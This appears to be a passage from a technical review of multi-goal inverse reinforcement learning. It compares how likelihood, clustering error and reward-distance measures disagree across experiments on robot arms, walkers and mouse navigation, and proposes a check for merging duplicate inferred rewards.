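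Measures can also give conflicting results in real experiments. Snoswell and colleagues found that starting EM from a random point hardly changed the held-out likelihood but raised the clustering error from 0.03 to 0.13 (0 is perfect). When they varied the assumed number of goals, clustering error reached a minimum, while GEVD only levelled off. We would expect this if GEVD doesn't penalise copies.

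On the reaching arm, CoMI-IRL grouped the recordings better than Ess-InfoGAIL did when given the correct K, but its individual rewards were further from the true ones. Its average EPIC distance was 0.71, compared with 0.62 for Ess-InfoGAIL. Combining the rewards for the two bends reduced CoMI-IRL's distance to 0.54. For the walker, Mone and colleagues also tried a standard clustering algorithm with twelve groups. It scored 0.45 for grouping, compared with CoMI-IRL's 0.78, yet both methods' best rewards were about 0.58 from the true ones.

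With animals, we have no true labels or rewards, so held-out likelihood is often the main guide. In the mouse labyrinth, PRISM's likelihood kept rising with the number of skills. Sheng and colleagues chose three partly because the improvement levelled off from four. They also reasoned that the labyrinth has two obvious goals, water and home, with exploration as a third, and they wanted to compare their results with SWIRL's. These are sensible reasons, but the likelihood alone didn't determine the number.

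We can also check the inferred rewards against each other, without knowing the true ones. For each pair, we take the best policy for one reward, measure how much value it loses under the other, then swap the rewards and repeat. If neither policy loses anything, we can count the two rewards as one. This would remove the copies in the table, but it wouldn't merge the elbow-up and elbow-down rewards if each penalised the other bend. In the corridor, it would merge the reward of the thirsty mouse with that of the mouse that dislikes stepping right, so we should repeat the check in a changed environment, such as the ring.
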